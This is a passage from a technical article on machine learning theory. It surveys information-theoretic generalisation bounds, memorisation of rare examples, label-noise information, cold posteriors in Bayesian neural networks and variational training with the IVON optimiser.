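The failure is more serious in stochastic convex optimisation. Here the weights are a vector, usually of length at most 1, and the loss on each example is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the weights with a limited slope. The learner aims to get within ε of the lowest expected loss. About 1/ε² examples are enough, however many weights there are, and methods such as stochastic gradient descent need no more.

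In Livni's problem, each example z has d independent coordinates, each equal to +1/√d or −1/√d with an unknown bias. The loss is the squared distance ‖w − z‖², so the best weights are the mean μ of the source. Expanding the square shows that the expected gap is 2E[w·(z̄ − μ)], where z̄ is the average of the n training examples. This average typically lies within about 1/√n of μ, so no learner with weights of length at most 1 can have an expected gap above 2/√n.

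Suppose there are 10,000 examples, each with a million unbiased coordinates, and the learner returns their mean, z̄. Its excess loss is 0.0001 and its generalisation gap is 0.0002. Each coordinate of z̄ contains 5.3 nats of information about the training set, so z̄ contains 5.3 million nats in total.

| Way of bounding the gap | Value |
|---|---|
| Actual gap | 0.0002 |
| Stability: replacing one example moves z̄ by at most 2/n | 0.0008 |
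| Weights have length at most 1 | 0.02 |
| Conditional mutual information | 4.7 |
| Mutual information | 65 |

Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues also describe a case in which most information-based bounds fail and stability explains the small gap.

The information bounds fail here because a tiny difference can be easy to detect. The inner product of z̄ with a training example is larger than with a fresh example by 1/n on average, which is 0.0001. These products vary by chance by about 1/√(nd), or 0.00001, so anyone who has the weights can recognise a training example with a margin of ten standard deviations. The generalisation gap is twice the average difference, or 0.0002. Adding coordinates makes the training examples easier to recognise but does not widen the gap.

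The mutual information bound is also proportional to σ, and the table uses σ = 2 because the loss lies between 0 and 4. But for any fixed weights, the loss on a random example from this source varies only by about 2/√d, or 0.002, because a million independent terms mostly cancel. With σ = 0.002 the bound falls from 65 to 0.065. Using this smaller σ requires knowing that the coordinates are independent, so a guarantee for every source has to allow for the whole range of the loss.

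### Every accurate learner keeps a lot

Livni proved that rounding or adding noise cannot solve the problem, even though the averaging learner keeps more digits than it needs. For every learner with excess loss ε below 1/54, there is a source for which the information is at least of order d/(ε⁵n⁶), up to logarithmic factors. The same holds for information about one example at a time. A finer analysis shows that the information bound is at best of order √(d/n), which is about 10 in the example above and is the same rate that counting the weights gives.

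Livni's proof uses fingerprinting, a technique from research on privacy attacks. Suppose the bias of each coordinate is random. An accurate learner has to estimate most of the biases better than a fixed guess would. It can learn about them only from the examples, and it cannot separate a bias from the chance fluctuation in those examples, so each weight is correlated with the fluctuation in its own coordinate. He shows that two suitably scaled quantities with correlation β have at least β⁴/8 nats of mutual information. This is small for one coordinate, but it adds up over d coordinates.

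Conditional mutual information cannot grow with d in this way because it is at most n bits. In 2023 Mahdi Haghifam and colleagues found a convex problem where the generalisation bound based on conditional mutual information fails for gradient descent. *Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Attias, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2024) proved that this bound fails for every learner that needs only the minimum number of examples. The proof keeps Livni's examples and uses the linear loss −w·z. If d is at least of order n² log n, every learner that reliably gets within ε of the best loss has a conditional mutual information of order 1/ε² for some source. Learning requires on the order of 1/ε² examples, so at that sample size the information is proportional to n and the bound doesn't shrink. For strongly convex losses, which curve upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount, the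 information and the required sample size are both of order 1/ε, so the bound fails there too.

More data helps, because a learner with more than 1/ε² examples can pick 1/ε² of them at random and ignore the rest, so the information it keeps about its data stops growing. But the learner needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ examples to bring the bound down to ε. At ε = 0.1, that is about a hundred times as many as learning requires.

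Attias and colleagues also built an attack that uses the information. The attacker receives the weights, the source and one example, and must decide whether the example was in the training set. For their hard sources, the attacker almost never mistakes a fresh example for a training example, and with constant probability it correctly identifies a constant fraction of the training set.

These results apply to learners that must be accurate on every source in a family. As *An Accuracy-Information Tradeoff for Loss-Difference Conditional Mutual Information* points out, a learner that always returns the best weights for one source is perfectly accurate on that source, and its weights contain no information about the sample. The lower bounds arise because the source is unknown.

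The same paper shows that the problem remains when an observer sees only each pair's loss difference, the quantity in Wang and Mao's bound, instead of the weights. The theorem covers linear predictors with a smooth convex loss, such as logistic regression, when the number of dimensions is at least a fixed multiple of n. At the optimal sample size, for every accurate learner there is some source for which the loss differences contain on the order of n bits of information. Adding normal noise with standard deviation τ to the differences reduces this to order n/(1 + (τ/ε)²), so noise as large as ε still leaves a constant fraction of a bit per pair.

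Experiments with ridge regression and logistic regression used between 50 and 3,000 examples, each with 64 dimensions. In every run, the loss differences contained at least about 0.9 bits of information per pair. For ridge regression, the usual bounds, which scale the information by the range of the loss, stayed above 2 while the generalisation gap fell to 0.0003. A bound that used only the typical size of the loss differences, with no information term, was within 13% of the gap.

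### A bound on a simplified copy

Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi (2025), in *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization*, found a way around the lower bounds. They draw a random matrix independently of the data, use it to project the weights into a few dimensions, add noise, and project the result back. Their bound has one term for the information in this copy and another for the difference between its generalisation gap and the original's. The two sets of weights don't have to make the same predictions, as long as their gaps are close on average.

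For the linear problem of Attias and colleagues, projecting to a single dimension is enough to give a bound of 8LR/√n, where L is the steepest slope of the loss and R is the greatest length of the weights. The bound holds for every learner, every source and any number of weights. This is evidence that the information approach can give the right rate, but in the example with a million coordinates the bound is 0.16, while the elementary argument from the length of the weights gives 0.02.

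Sefidgaran and colleagues also conclude that memorisation is not necessary for good generalisation. For any learner in the linear problem, they construct a simplified learner with nearly the same generalisation gap, from which no attacker can reliably identify a substantial part of the training set. Their theorem guarantees a similar gap but not a similar test error. They note that the simplified learner does not meet the conditions of Attias and colleagues' theorem, so the two results are compatible.

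### Rare cases

In the convex problems, traces of individual examples are a by-product of estimating a mean, and no single example matters much. Vitaly Feldman argued in 2020 that in many realistic tasks, learners are accurate because they store individual examples. He describes data as a mixture of many kinds of case with very unequal frequencies, where knowing the label of one kind doesn't help with another. In a training set of n examples, many kinds appear exactly once. If the frequencies have a long tail, a kind that appears once typically makes up about 1/n of all data, so failing to store its example adds roughly 1/n to the test error. Other examples that appear once are outliers that will never recur. The learner can't tell the two apart, so it does best to fit them all.

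Suppose half of all pictures belong to common kinds that every learner gets right. The other half are spread evenly over 25,000 rare kinds, each with one of ten labels chosen at random. With 50,000 training pictures, each rare kind appears once on average. About 37% of the rare kinds never appear, 37% appear once and 26% appear more than once. A learner guesses whenever it has no stored label.

| Rare kinds the learner stores | Training error | Test error | Information, at most (bits) | Bound on the gap |
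|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 45% | 0 | 0 |
| Those it saw at least twice | 16.6% | 33.1% | 20,800 | 38 points |
| All those it saw | 0% | 16.6% | 23,700 | 41 points |

The information here is only about which kinds were in the sample, because the labels are facts about the source. The two learners that store labels both have a generalisation gap of about 16.6 points, but the one with more information has half the test error of the other.

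Brown and colleagues described prediction tasks in which an accurate learner must store nearly everything about many of its examples, including details that turn out to be irrelevant. From one example of a kind, a learner can't determine which features define that kind, so it has to keep them all. Feldman and colleagues (2025) have since proved trade-offs, for simple two-class problems, between the number of examples and the information an accurate learner must memorise.

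Language models store rare material. Harutyunyan (2023), in *On Information Captured by Neural Networks*, lists personal details, facts, idioms and long passages that they reproduce word for word. Facts and idioms fit Feldman's argument well, because nobody can work out a stranger's birthplace from general patterns, or the meaning of an idiom from its separate words.

The models can't store everything, however. Morris and colleagues estimate that a model can store 3.6 bits per weight, so with 20 training tokens per weight it has room for 0.18 bits per token. A training loss of 2 nats leaves about 2.9 bits of each token unpredicted, which is sixteen times what the model has room for. They also trained models on data sets of increasing size. The models memorised until their capacity was full, then began to generalise and memorised less about individual texts. A fixed capacity can therefore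 push a model towards general patterns without an explicit penalty on information, although it still leaves room for some rare cases.

With an explicit penalty, a learner should store a case only if it occurs often enough in the training set. In the example with rare kinds, storing a ten-way label adds at least ln 10, or 2.3 nats, to the KL term and reduces the log loss by up to 2.3 nats each time the kind occurs. If the KL penalty has weight β, storing a label therefore improves the objective only for kinds that occur more than β times. At β = 1, storing the label of a kind that occurs once leaves the objective unchanged at best. At β = 1.5 the learner no longer stores these labels, which moves it from the last row of the table to the middle one and doubles its test error. At β = 0.1 it would store the label of every kind it saw, even if the network needed several times the minimum information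 to do so. This may help explain why cold posteriors perform well.

Mislabelled examples are an argument for a stronger penalty on the information a learner extracts. Harutyunyan notes that memorising wrong labels considerably worsens test performance in typical deep learning, though not in some special settings. A network that fits a wrong label tends to get similar inputs wrong. But the learner may be unable to distinguish a mislabelled picture from a correctly labelled rare one, since each occurs once and disagrees with the general pattern. A penalty strong enough to prevent memorising the first will usually prevent memorising the second, so whether extracting less information helps depends on which is more common in the data.

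## Experiments that limit information or make inference more exact

Theory doesn't settle whether limiting information helps or hurts on real data, so researchers have limited it in real networks and measured the test error. Others have brought training closer to exact inference, where the information argument is best justified, and have found that predictions do not always improve.

### Noise on the weights

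Kunze and colleagues tested their argument by training networks with a fixed amount of noise on every weight. The ratio of the prior variance to the noise variance sets the capacity per weight, so they could choose the capacity in advance. They trained an image classifier with six convolutional layers of 128 channels each on the first 5,000 images of CIFAR-10. At high capacity, the network fitted the training labels well but gave poor probabilities on new images. As they added noise, the training fit got worse and the test fit got better until the two met. With still more noise, the network could no longer make good predictions.

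The information argument predicts this pattern, but the bound doesn't help find the peak. A network of that shape has roughly 750,000 weights. The bound on an error rate is informative only if the weights hold less than 2n nats of information about the training data. For 5,000 images, that is 14,400 bits, or 0.019 bits per weight. The noise variance would have to be about 37 times the prior variance to make the capacity that low.

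Most of their other experiments used only 200 handwritten digits from MNIST and a variational autoencoder, a network that reduces each picture to a few numbers (here two) and reconstructs it from them. The score, a lower bound on the log probability that the model gave to new digits, again peaked at an intermediate capacity. They repeated the experiment with small pictures of clothing at 5, 2 and 1 bits per weight. At 5 bits the reconstructions were overconfident, with most pixels close to pure black or white, and at 1 bit the network learned nothing useful. At 2 bits, which means noise with a standard deviation about a quarter of the prior's, the network gave sensible shades of grey for uncertain pixels.

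They also varied the number of training digits. A model with a total capacity of 330 kilobits scored about the same however many digits it was trained on, while models with more capacity overfitted small training sets and improved steeply with larger ones. Kunze and colleagues conclude that users should choose the capacity according to the amount of data. But 330 kilobits is more than 500 times the 577 bits at which the bound becomes informative for 200 digits. It is also more than the digits themselves contain, which is at most 156,800 bits if each of the 784 pixels in a picture is either black or white. A limit of 330 kilobits therefore doesn't restrict how much the model can learn from 200 digits, and the noise must have regularised the network in a way that the total capacity doesn't measure.

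Networks with more layers also reached a larger total capacity before they overfitted, so the noise on each weight predicted overfitting better than the total capacity, which is the quantity the theorem uses. The score at a given capacity depended on the prior as well. When Kunze and colleagues removed the prior, which makes the capacity infinite, the network overfitted more at low noise but still generalised well at high noise. They say that their framework does not explain this result, and suggest that the small architecture limited the network enough. They recommend choosing the capacity by its score on held-out data, as with any other regulariser.

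### Information about true, random and wrong labels

Achille and Soatto limited the information in the weights by adding a penalty to the log loss. The penalty was the KL divergence from a prior, which they used to measure that information, multiplied by a factor β. They used the network that Zhang and colleagues had used to fit random labels on CIFAR-10.

With random labels, the network went abruptly from fitting everything to fitting almost nothing as β passed 1. Their theory had predicted this, because storing a nat of random labels lowers the training loss by at most one nat. As expected, the information the network needed grew in proportion to the number of pictures with random labels and levelled off with true ones. Test accuracy on true labels was highest near β = 1. This is better evidence for the argument than the capacity experiments, because the limit takes effect where the theory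 predicts.

Blier and Ollivier saw the same thing with ordinary variational training, which has β = 1. Gradient descent could fit a network with three hidden layers to random labels on MNIST. Under variational training, the same network kept no information in its weights, and its predictions were no better than chance. With true labels, variational training compressed the data, and about half of the compressed description was information in the weights.

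Real datasets contain some wrong labels. In *Improving Generalization by Controlling Label-Noise Information in Neural Network Weights*, Harutyunyan, Reing and colleagues (2020) studied training that limits only the information the weights hold about the labels beyond what the inputs already provide, I(W; labels | inputs). They argue that limiting this information should take priority, because the amount a network needs to fit noisy labels grows in proportion to the number of training examples n, and Xu and Raginsky's bound then stops shrinking as n grows.

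They also show that limiting this information prevents a network from fitting all the wrong labels. If 80% of the MNIST labels are changed to a random incorrect digit, each label has an entropy of 3.26 bits given its image. If a network predicts the training labels with error rate r, the remaining uncertainty about each label is at most H(r) + r log₂ 9, where H(r) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability r. The weights must contain at least the difference between 3.26 bits and this bound for each example. The error rate on the training labels is therefore at least 80% with no label-noise information, and at least 40.5% with one bit per example.

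The information that the weights hold about the labels is too hard to calculate during training, so Harutyunyan and colleagues limit it indirectly. The labels affect the weights only through the gradients, and the gradients of the earlier layers are computed from the gradient at the last layer, so controlling that one is enough. An auxiliary network predicts the last-layer gradient from the inputs without using the labels, and the part it can't predict serves as an estimate of the label information. One version of the method penalises that part, and another trains the classifier on the predicted gradients instead of the real ones.

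On MNIST with 80% wrong labels, the method reached 20% training accuracy and stayed there, which is what a network that predicts the true labels would score, because only 20% of the training labels are correct. It also did well on correctly labelled images. Networks with dropout or weight decay soon went above 20% on the training set, so they were memorising wrong labels, and they did poorly on correctly labelled images even though both methods had been tuned on held-out data. The paper also reports large improvements over standard training on noisy versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and on a set of clothing images whose original labels were unreliable.

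The theorem doesn't directly cover this success, because it compares training error with error on new examples from the same source, which here would have wrong labels too. A classifier that always gives the true digit has 20% accuracy on both, so the gap between its errors is zero. The network does well on clean labels because the true digit is still the most likely label in the noisy data, at 20% against about 9% for each of the others. The experiment also suits a limit on information unusually well, since most of the labels the network could memorise were wrong.

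### How much variational training compresses

The variational objective can also be read as a description length. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the pictures, but only the sender has the labels. If they agree on a network and a prior, the sender can transmit the labels in a number of bits equal to the variational objective. The KL penalty is the number of bits needed to describe the weights, and the log loss is the number needed to correct their mistakes. Variational training minimises this length directly, so it ought to produce short descriptions.

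Blier and Ollivier compared it with prequential coding, which never describes the weights. The sender transmits a small first block of labels without compression. Both sides train the same network on that block with the same random seed, so they get the same weights. The sender uses this network's probabilities to encode the next block, then both sides retrain on everything sent so far, and they repeat this until all the labels are sent. The total length is the sum of the log losses on blocks that the network had not yet seen, so it is short only if the network generalises well from every amount of data. Subtracting the final network's log loss on the same labels from this total gives an estimate of how much information its weights contain about them.

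| Code | MNIST labels, kilobits | Test accuracy | CIFAR-10 labels, kilobits | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | 199 | 10% | 166 | 10% |
| Variational | 22.2 | 98.2% | 89.0 | 66.5% |
| Prequential | 4.10 | 99.5% | 45.3 | 93.3% |

Over all the networks and settings tested, the best prequential code was less than a fifth as long as the best variational code on MNIST and about half as long on CIFAR-10. The best variational codes came from small networks. The best prequential code on CIFAR-10 came from a large network with data augmentation (random changes to the training pictures, such as flips). Because a large network overfits when it has seen only a few examples, this one needed about 5,000 pictures before its running total was shorter than the uncompressed length.

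For comparison, storing the weights of an accurate CIFAR-10 network at 32 bits each takes over 428 million bits, and methods for shrinking networks to run on phones still needed over 14 million. Networks that generalise well therefore do compress their labels, but earlier work had looked for this compression in the size of the stored weights, where it does not appear.

The poor variational result could have several causes. The variational code is longer than the exact Bayesian code by the KL divergence between the variational and exact posteriors. If exact inference with the same network and prior did as well as the prequential code on MNIST, that divergence would be about 18 kilobits, or 12,500 nats. The optimiser may have missed the best mean-field posterior, or the mean-field family may not contain a good one. Exact inference may also give a long code itself, because a Bayesian model with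 many weights can be slow to learn from few examples. Blier and Ollivier thought the prior was an unlikely cause, because several priors gave similar results. Their comparison can't separate the other explanations, since nobody could compute the exact code.

### Cold posteriors

If approximation were the main problem, better samplers should give better predictions. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, found that they did not. They sampled weights with a refined form of Langevin dynamics and averaged the predictions of the sampled networks. They also sampled from sharpened versions of the posterior,

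p_T(W|S) ∝ [ p(S|W) p(W) ]^(1/T),

where T is the temperature. T = 1 is the exact posterior, and as T approaches zero the distribution shrinks to a point estimate. A posterior with T below 1 is called a cold posterior. At T = 0.1 it treats every training example as if it had occurred ten times, and narrows the prior to match. (Multiplying the KL penalty by a factor below 1, as people do in variational training, is similar but leaves the prior alone.)

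For ResNet-20, an image classifier with 20 layers, the exact posterior predicted CIFAR-10 worse than a single network trained by stochastic gradient descent. Accuracy and log loss both improved greatly at temperatures below T = 0.1, and they stayed better than the single network's even at T = 0.0001. For a network that classified film reviews as positive or negative, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. Wenzel and colleagues found that earlier work had often used cold posteriors, sometimes by accident and in one case because of a programming mistake. Published variational methods had multiplied the KL penalty by factors from 1/2 down to 1/100,000.

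Cooling raises the information that a sampled weight contains about the training set. In the earlier problem of estimating one mean from 100 numbers, setting T = 0.5 halves the posterior variance and raises this information from 0.34 to 0.55 nats, and setting T = 0.1 raises it to 1.19 nats. The information bound gets looser as T falls, but the generalisation gap stays the same, and a single draw predicts better because it is closer to the posterior mean.

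Averaging predictions over many draws removes most of this benefit. In the same problem, the averaged prediction is best at T = 1, but only slightly better than at T = 0. If the prior and likelihood are correct, no other temperature can beat T = 1 on average for the averaged prediction. Wenzel and colleagues averaged their predictions and still found a large benefit from cooling, so the sampler, the prior or the likelihood must have been wrong.

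Cooling worsens the bound on the gap between training and test error, but a bound on the test error can still reflect the benefit of cooling because it includes the training loss, which falls as the randomly drawn weights get closer to a good set. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) used normal posteriors centred on the trained weights, with the same variance in every direction, and found that a PAC-Bayes bound correlated with performance on new data as the temperature varied.

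### The sampler, the likelihood and the prior

Wenzel and colleagues tested the sampler on small networks with data drawn from the networks' own prior, where T = 1 has to be best. They compared it with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slower method that converges to exact samples. The two agreed closely, and both did best at T = 1. Further checks on the large networks found no serious error in the simulation, and changing the batch size did not remove the need for cooling. The evidence that the sampler is accurate is good for the small networks, which had only ten units in each layer, but indirect for the large ones.

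"How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?" examines the prior as a possible cause of the cold posterior effect, in which a posterior sharpened by a temperature below 1 predicts better than the Bayes posterior. A ResNet-20 with weights drawn from a standard normal distribution gives high probability to the same few classes for almost any image, which is an unreasonable assumption to make before seeing data. But changing the prior variance didn't remove the effect, and larger networks needed lower temperatures to predict best.

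Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on networks of practical size, using 512 TPU chips. Each sample for CIFAR-10 took 70,248 small steps, and each step needed the gradient on the whole training set. The full run took as much computation as 60 million passes through the data by ordinary training, enough to train 300,000 networks for 200 passes each. They trained on 40,960 images without augmentation and averaged 720 samples. At T = 1 the result had better accuracy and log loss than both a single network trained by gradient descent and an average of 50 separately trained networks.

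Even this was not perfectly exact. On CIFAR-10, separate runs gave nearly the same distribution for about 91% of the predicted test probabilities, but the distributions of some individual weights clearly differed between runs. For making predictions, the agreement in probabilities matters more than the differences in weights.

Izmailov and colleagues attribute most of the cold posterior effect to data augmentation. When they reran Wenzel and colleagues' code without it, the effect disappeared. Augmentation shows the network many altered versions of each picture, but each picture still counts only once in the likelihood, so the posterior is wider than the evidence justifies. Lowering the temperature crudely accounts for the extra evidence. On this account the likelihood was wrong, so more exact inference would not help.

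Augmentation cannot explain why Wenzel and colleagues needed cooling on the film reviews, because their review model had none. Izmailov and colleagues sampled the same architecture and found that T = 1 gave the best accuracy and log loss of all the temperatures they tried. They used a better sampler and a prior variance of 1/40 instead of 1, and either change could explain the different result. The sampler is somewhat more likely, because in their tests a wide range of prior variances worked well, and priors with different shapes gave accuracies of 86.3% to 86.9% on the reviews.

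Near-exact inference clearly failed in one case, when the test pictures were blurred or noisy. The Hamiltonian Monte Carlo average then did worse than all the other methods, and under heavy corruption it did worse than a single ordinary network. Cooling helped on these pictures. The information bounds do not apply here, because they assume that test examples come from the same distribution as the training examples.

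Most of the evidence for a wrong prior comes from other settings. *Priors Matter* (2025) found that lower temperatures also improved Bayesian Q-learning, in which an agent learns the value of actions in a game, and attributes this to misspecified priors. This kind of learning starts with very little data, so the prior has more influence than it does in training on 50,000 pictures.

### Why a mean-field posterior may need cooling

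Mean-field training gives a separate reason for cooling that applies even when the prior and likelihood are correct. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) shows that a mean-field posterior is too narrow for the weights, as people usually say, but too wide for the predictions that matter most.

They prove this for linear regression, where the output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise. Let there be K weights with prior variance v, and n examples with noise variance s². Write V for the sum of the posterior variances of all the weights. For both the exact posterior and its mean-field approximation, the variance of the prediction, averaged over the training inputs, is

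(s²/n) × (K − V/v).

The formula follows because the exact posterior's precision matrix (the inverse of its covariance) is the prior's precision plus a term from the data, and both posteriors have the same average product with that matrix. The mean-field posterior has the smaller V, so its predictions are more uncertain on inputs like the training inputs.

In the earlier example of 1,000 weights whose predictions depend only on a scaled sum, the exact posterior variance of the prediction is 0.001. The mean-field posterior can only narrow each weight separately, to a variance of ½, so its prediction also has variance ½, 500 times too large. Cooling the mean-field posterior keeps its means and multiplies all its variances by T, so T = 0.002 corrects the prediction exactly.

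| Posterior | Variance of the prediction | Information in one draw, nats | Excess loss of the averaged prediction, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.001 | 0.35 | 0.0005 |
| Mean-field | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.036 |
| Mean-field, T = 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.35 | 0.0005 |

Information here means information about the random details of the training sample, with the true weights held fixed. Mean-field training limits it far more than exact inference does, and its predictions are worse. Cooling raises the information to its value under exact inference, and the loss falls. In the earlier problem with two correlated weights, a mean-field draw held more information than an exact one, so the mean-field approximation can retain either too much information or too little.

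The correction works only for familiar inputs. If the prediction for a new input depends on a combination of the weights that the data never tested, the exact variance is still 1, as under the prior, and the mean-field variance is ½. Cooling to T = 0.002 reduces the mean-field variance to 0.001, which makes the prediction badly overconfident. Odgers and colleagues also found this pattern in regression on real data. On test inputs like the training ones, the approximation came closest to the exact posterior at a temperature below 1. On unfamiliar inputs, the best temperature was higher and often above 1.

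The proof doesn't cover neural networks. As a first test, Odgers and colleagues trained a small and a large network on the same simple curve, and the larger network's predictions were much less certain in the region where there was training data. The theory suggests this result because most directions in a large network's weights have little effect on the loss.

A broader comparison, *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026), trained classifiers on MNIST, clothing pictures and CIFAR-10 with seven methods of approximate inference, four families of prior and temperatures from 1 down to one ten-millionth. It left out data augmentation to avoid confounding the results. The choice of method made a large difference, while the choice of prior made almost none. The two mean-field methods improved strongly as the temperature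 was lowered, but were the weakest of the seven even at their best temperatures. Methods that train several networks together and push them apart depended less on temperature, and often matched or beat ordinary training.

This is strong evidence that poor approximation explains the cold posterior effect in mean-field training, because the effect appeared without augmentation and under every prior. It is weaker evidence about exact posteriors. Cheng and colleagues tried only simple priors with fixed settings, did limited tuning, and chose settings by accuracy rather than log loss. They cite earlier work in which heavier-tailed priors reduced the effect under Langevin-type sampling, and other work in which a more careful treatment of augmentation did not remove it. The effect therefore probably has more than one cause, with both the likelihood and the prior mattering for accurate samplers.

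### Variational training of large networks

For years variational training also had a practical problem, which was that it did not work well on large networks. Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, introduced an optimiser called IVON that made it competitive. At each step, IVON draws weights from the current mean-field posterior, computes the gradient there, and multiplies it by the noise it has just added, divided by the noise variance. On average this product equals the curvature of the loss. IVON then gives each weight a noise variance of

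1 / ( λ(h + δ) ),

where h is a running average of the curvature, δ is the weight decay, and λ is the number of examples that the posterior counts. Weights that affect the loss strongly get little noise. The computation costs nearly the same as AdamW, the standard optimiser for language models.

Shen and colleagues set λ to the true number of examples, so they did not cool the posterior, except when adapting pretrained models to small datasets. They trained image classifiers with 11 to 26 million weights and compared three kinds of training. Calibration error is the gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy.

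| Test accuracy (calibration error) | AdamW | Gradient descent | IVON, mean weights | IVON, average of 64 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.2% (0.066) | 76.6% (0.038) | 77.3% (0.035) | 77.5% (0.022) |
| TinyImageNet | 47.3% (0.421) | 61.4% (0.138) | 62.4% (0.150) | 62.7% (0.019) |
| CIFAR-100 | 64.1% (0.278) | 74.5% (0.113) | 74.5% (0.152) | 75.1% (0.021) |

AdamW overfitted the smaller datasets badly and IVON did not, as we would expect if noise limits the information in the weights. But plain gradient descent, with no added noise, was nearly as accurate as IVON. The mean weights alone gave most of IVON's gain in accuracy, and they are a point estimate, so a bound on the information in noisy draws doesn't cover them. Averaging over the noise mainly improved calibration.

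IVON also achieved lower perplexity than AdamW when training versions of GPT-2 from scratch on about 50 billion tokens. Perplexity is the exponential of the average log loss per token, so lower is better. IVON reached 12.6 against AdamW's 13.0 with 773 million weights, 14.1 against 14.5 with 355 million, and 17.9 against 18.1 with 125 million. IVON's training loss was as good as AdamW's or better, so a smaller gap between training and test loss can't be the whole reason for the improvement. Even the largest model had about 65 training tokens per weight, so there was probably little overfitting to prevent.

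Later work extending IVON tunes its noise for performance instead of using the width that Bayes' rule would give, and leaves open how much the noise should depend on the data. *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning* (2025) used IVON to fine-tune language models through a small set of added weights. Each run processed at most 40,000 examples but set λ to 500,000 or a million, which counts the data at least 12 times over and amounts to a temperature of 0.08 or lower. *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (2026) uses λ as a control in reinforcement learning, where a smaller value adds more noise and makes the model try more varied answers.

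In *SVRG and Beyond via Posterior Correction* (2025), a correction to IVON's gradients lowered the perplexity of a GPT-2 with 125 million weights. The correction took extra computation, and using that computation for batches three times as large instead gave about the same result.

IVON can also be unstable. *Direct Message Approximation (DMA)* (2026), which proposes a rival method, reports that IVON diverged in 14 of 20 runs on a network with only 83 weights, trained on 200 examples, even after an exhaustive search for good settings. Cheng and colleagues' IVON runs finished, but predicted worse than ordinary training and needed strong cooling. By contrast, Shen and colleagues had matched or beaten ordinary training with IVON at T = 1. The two groups used different networks, priors and amounts of tuning, and no published experiment has yet varied these one at a time to find out which caused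 the difference.
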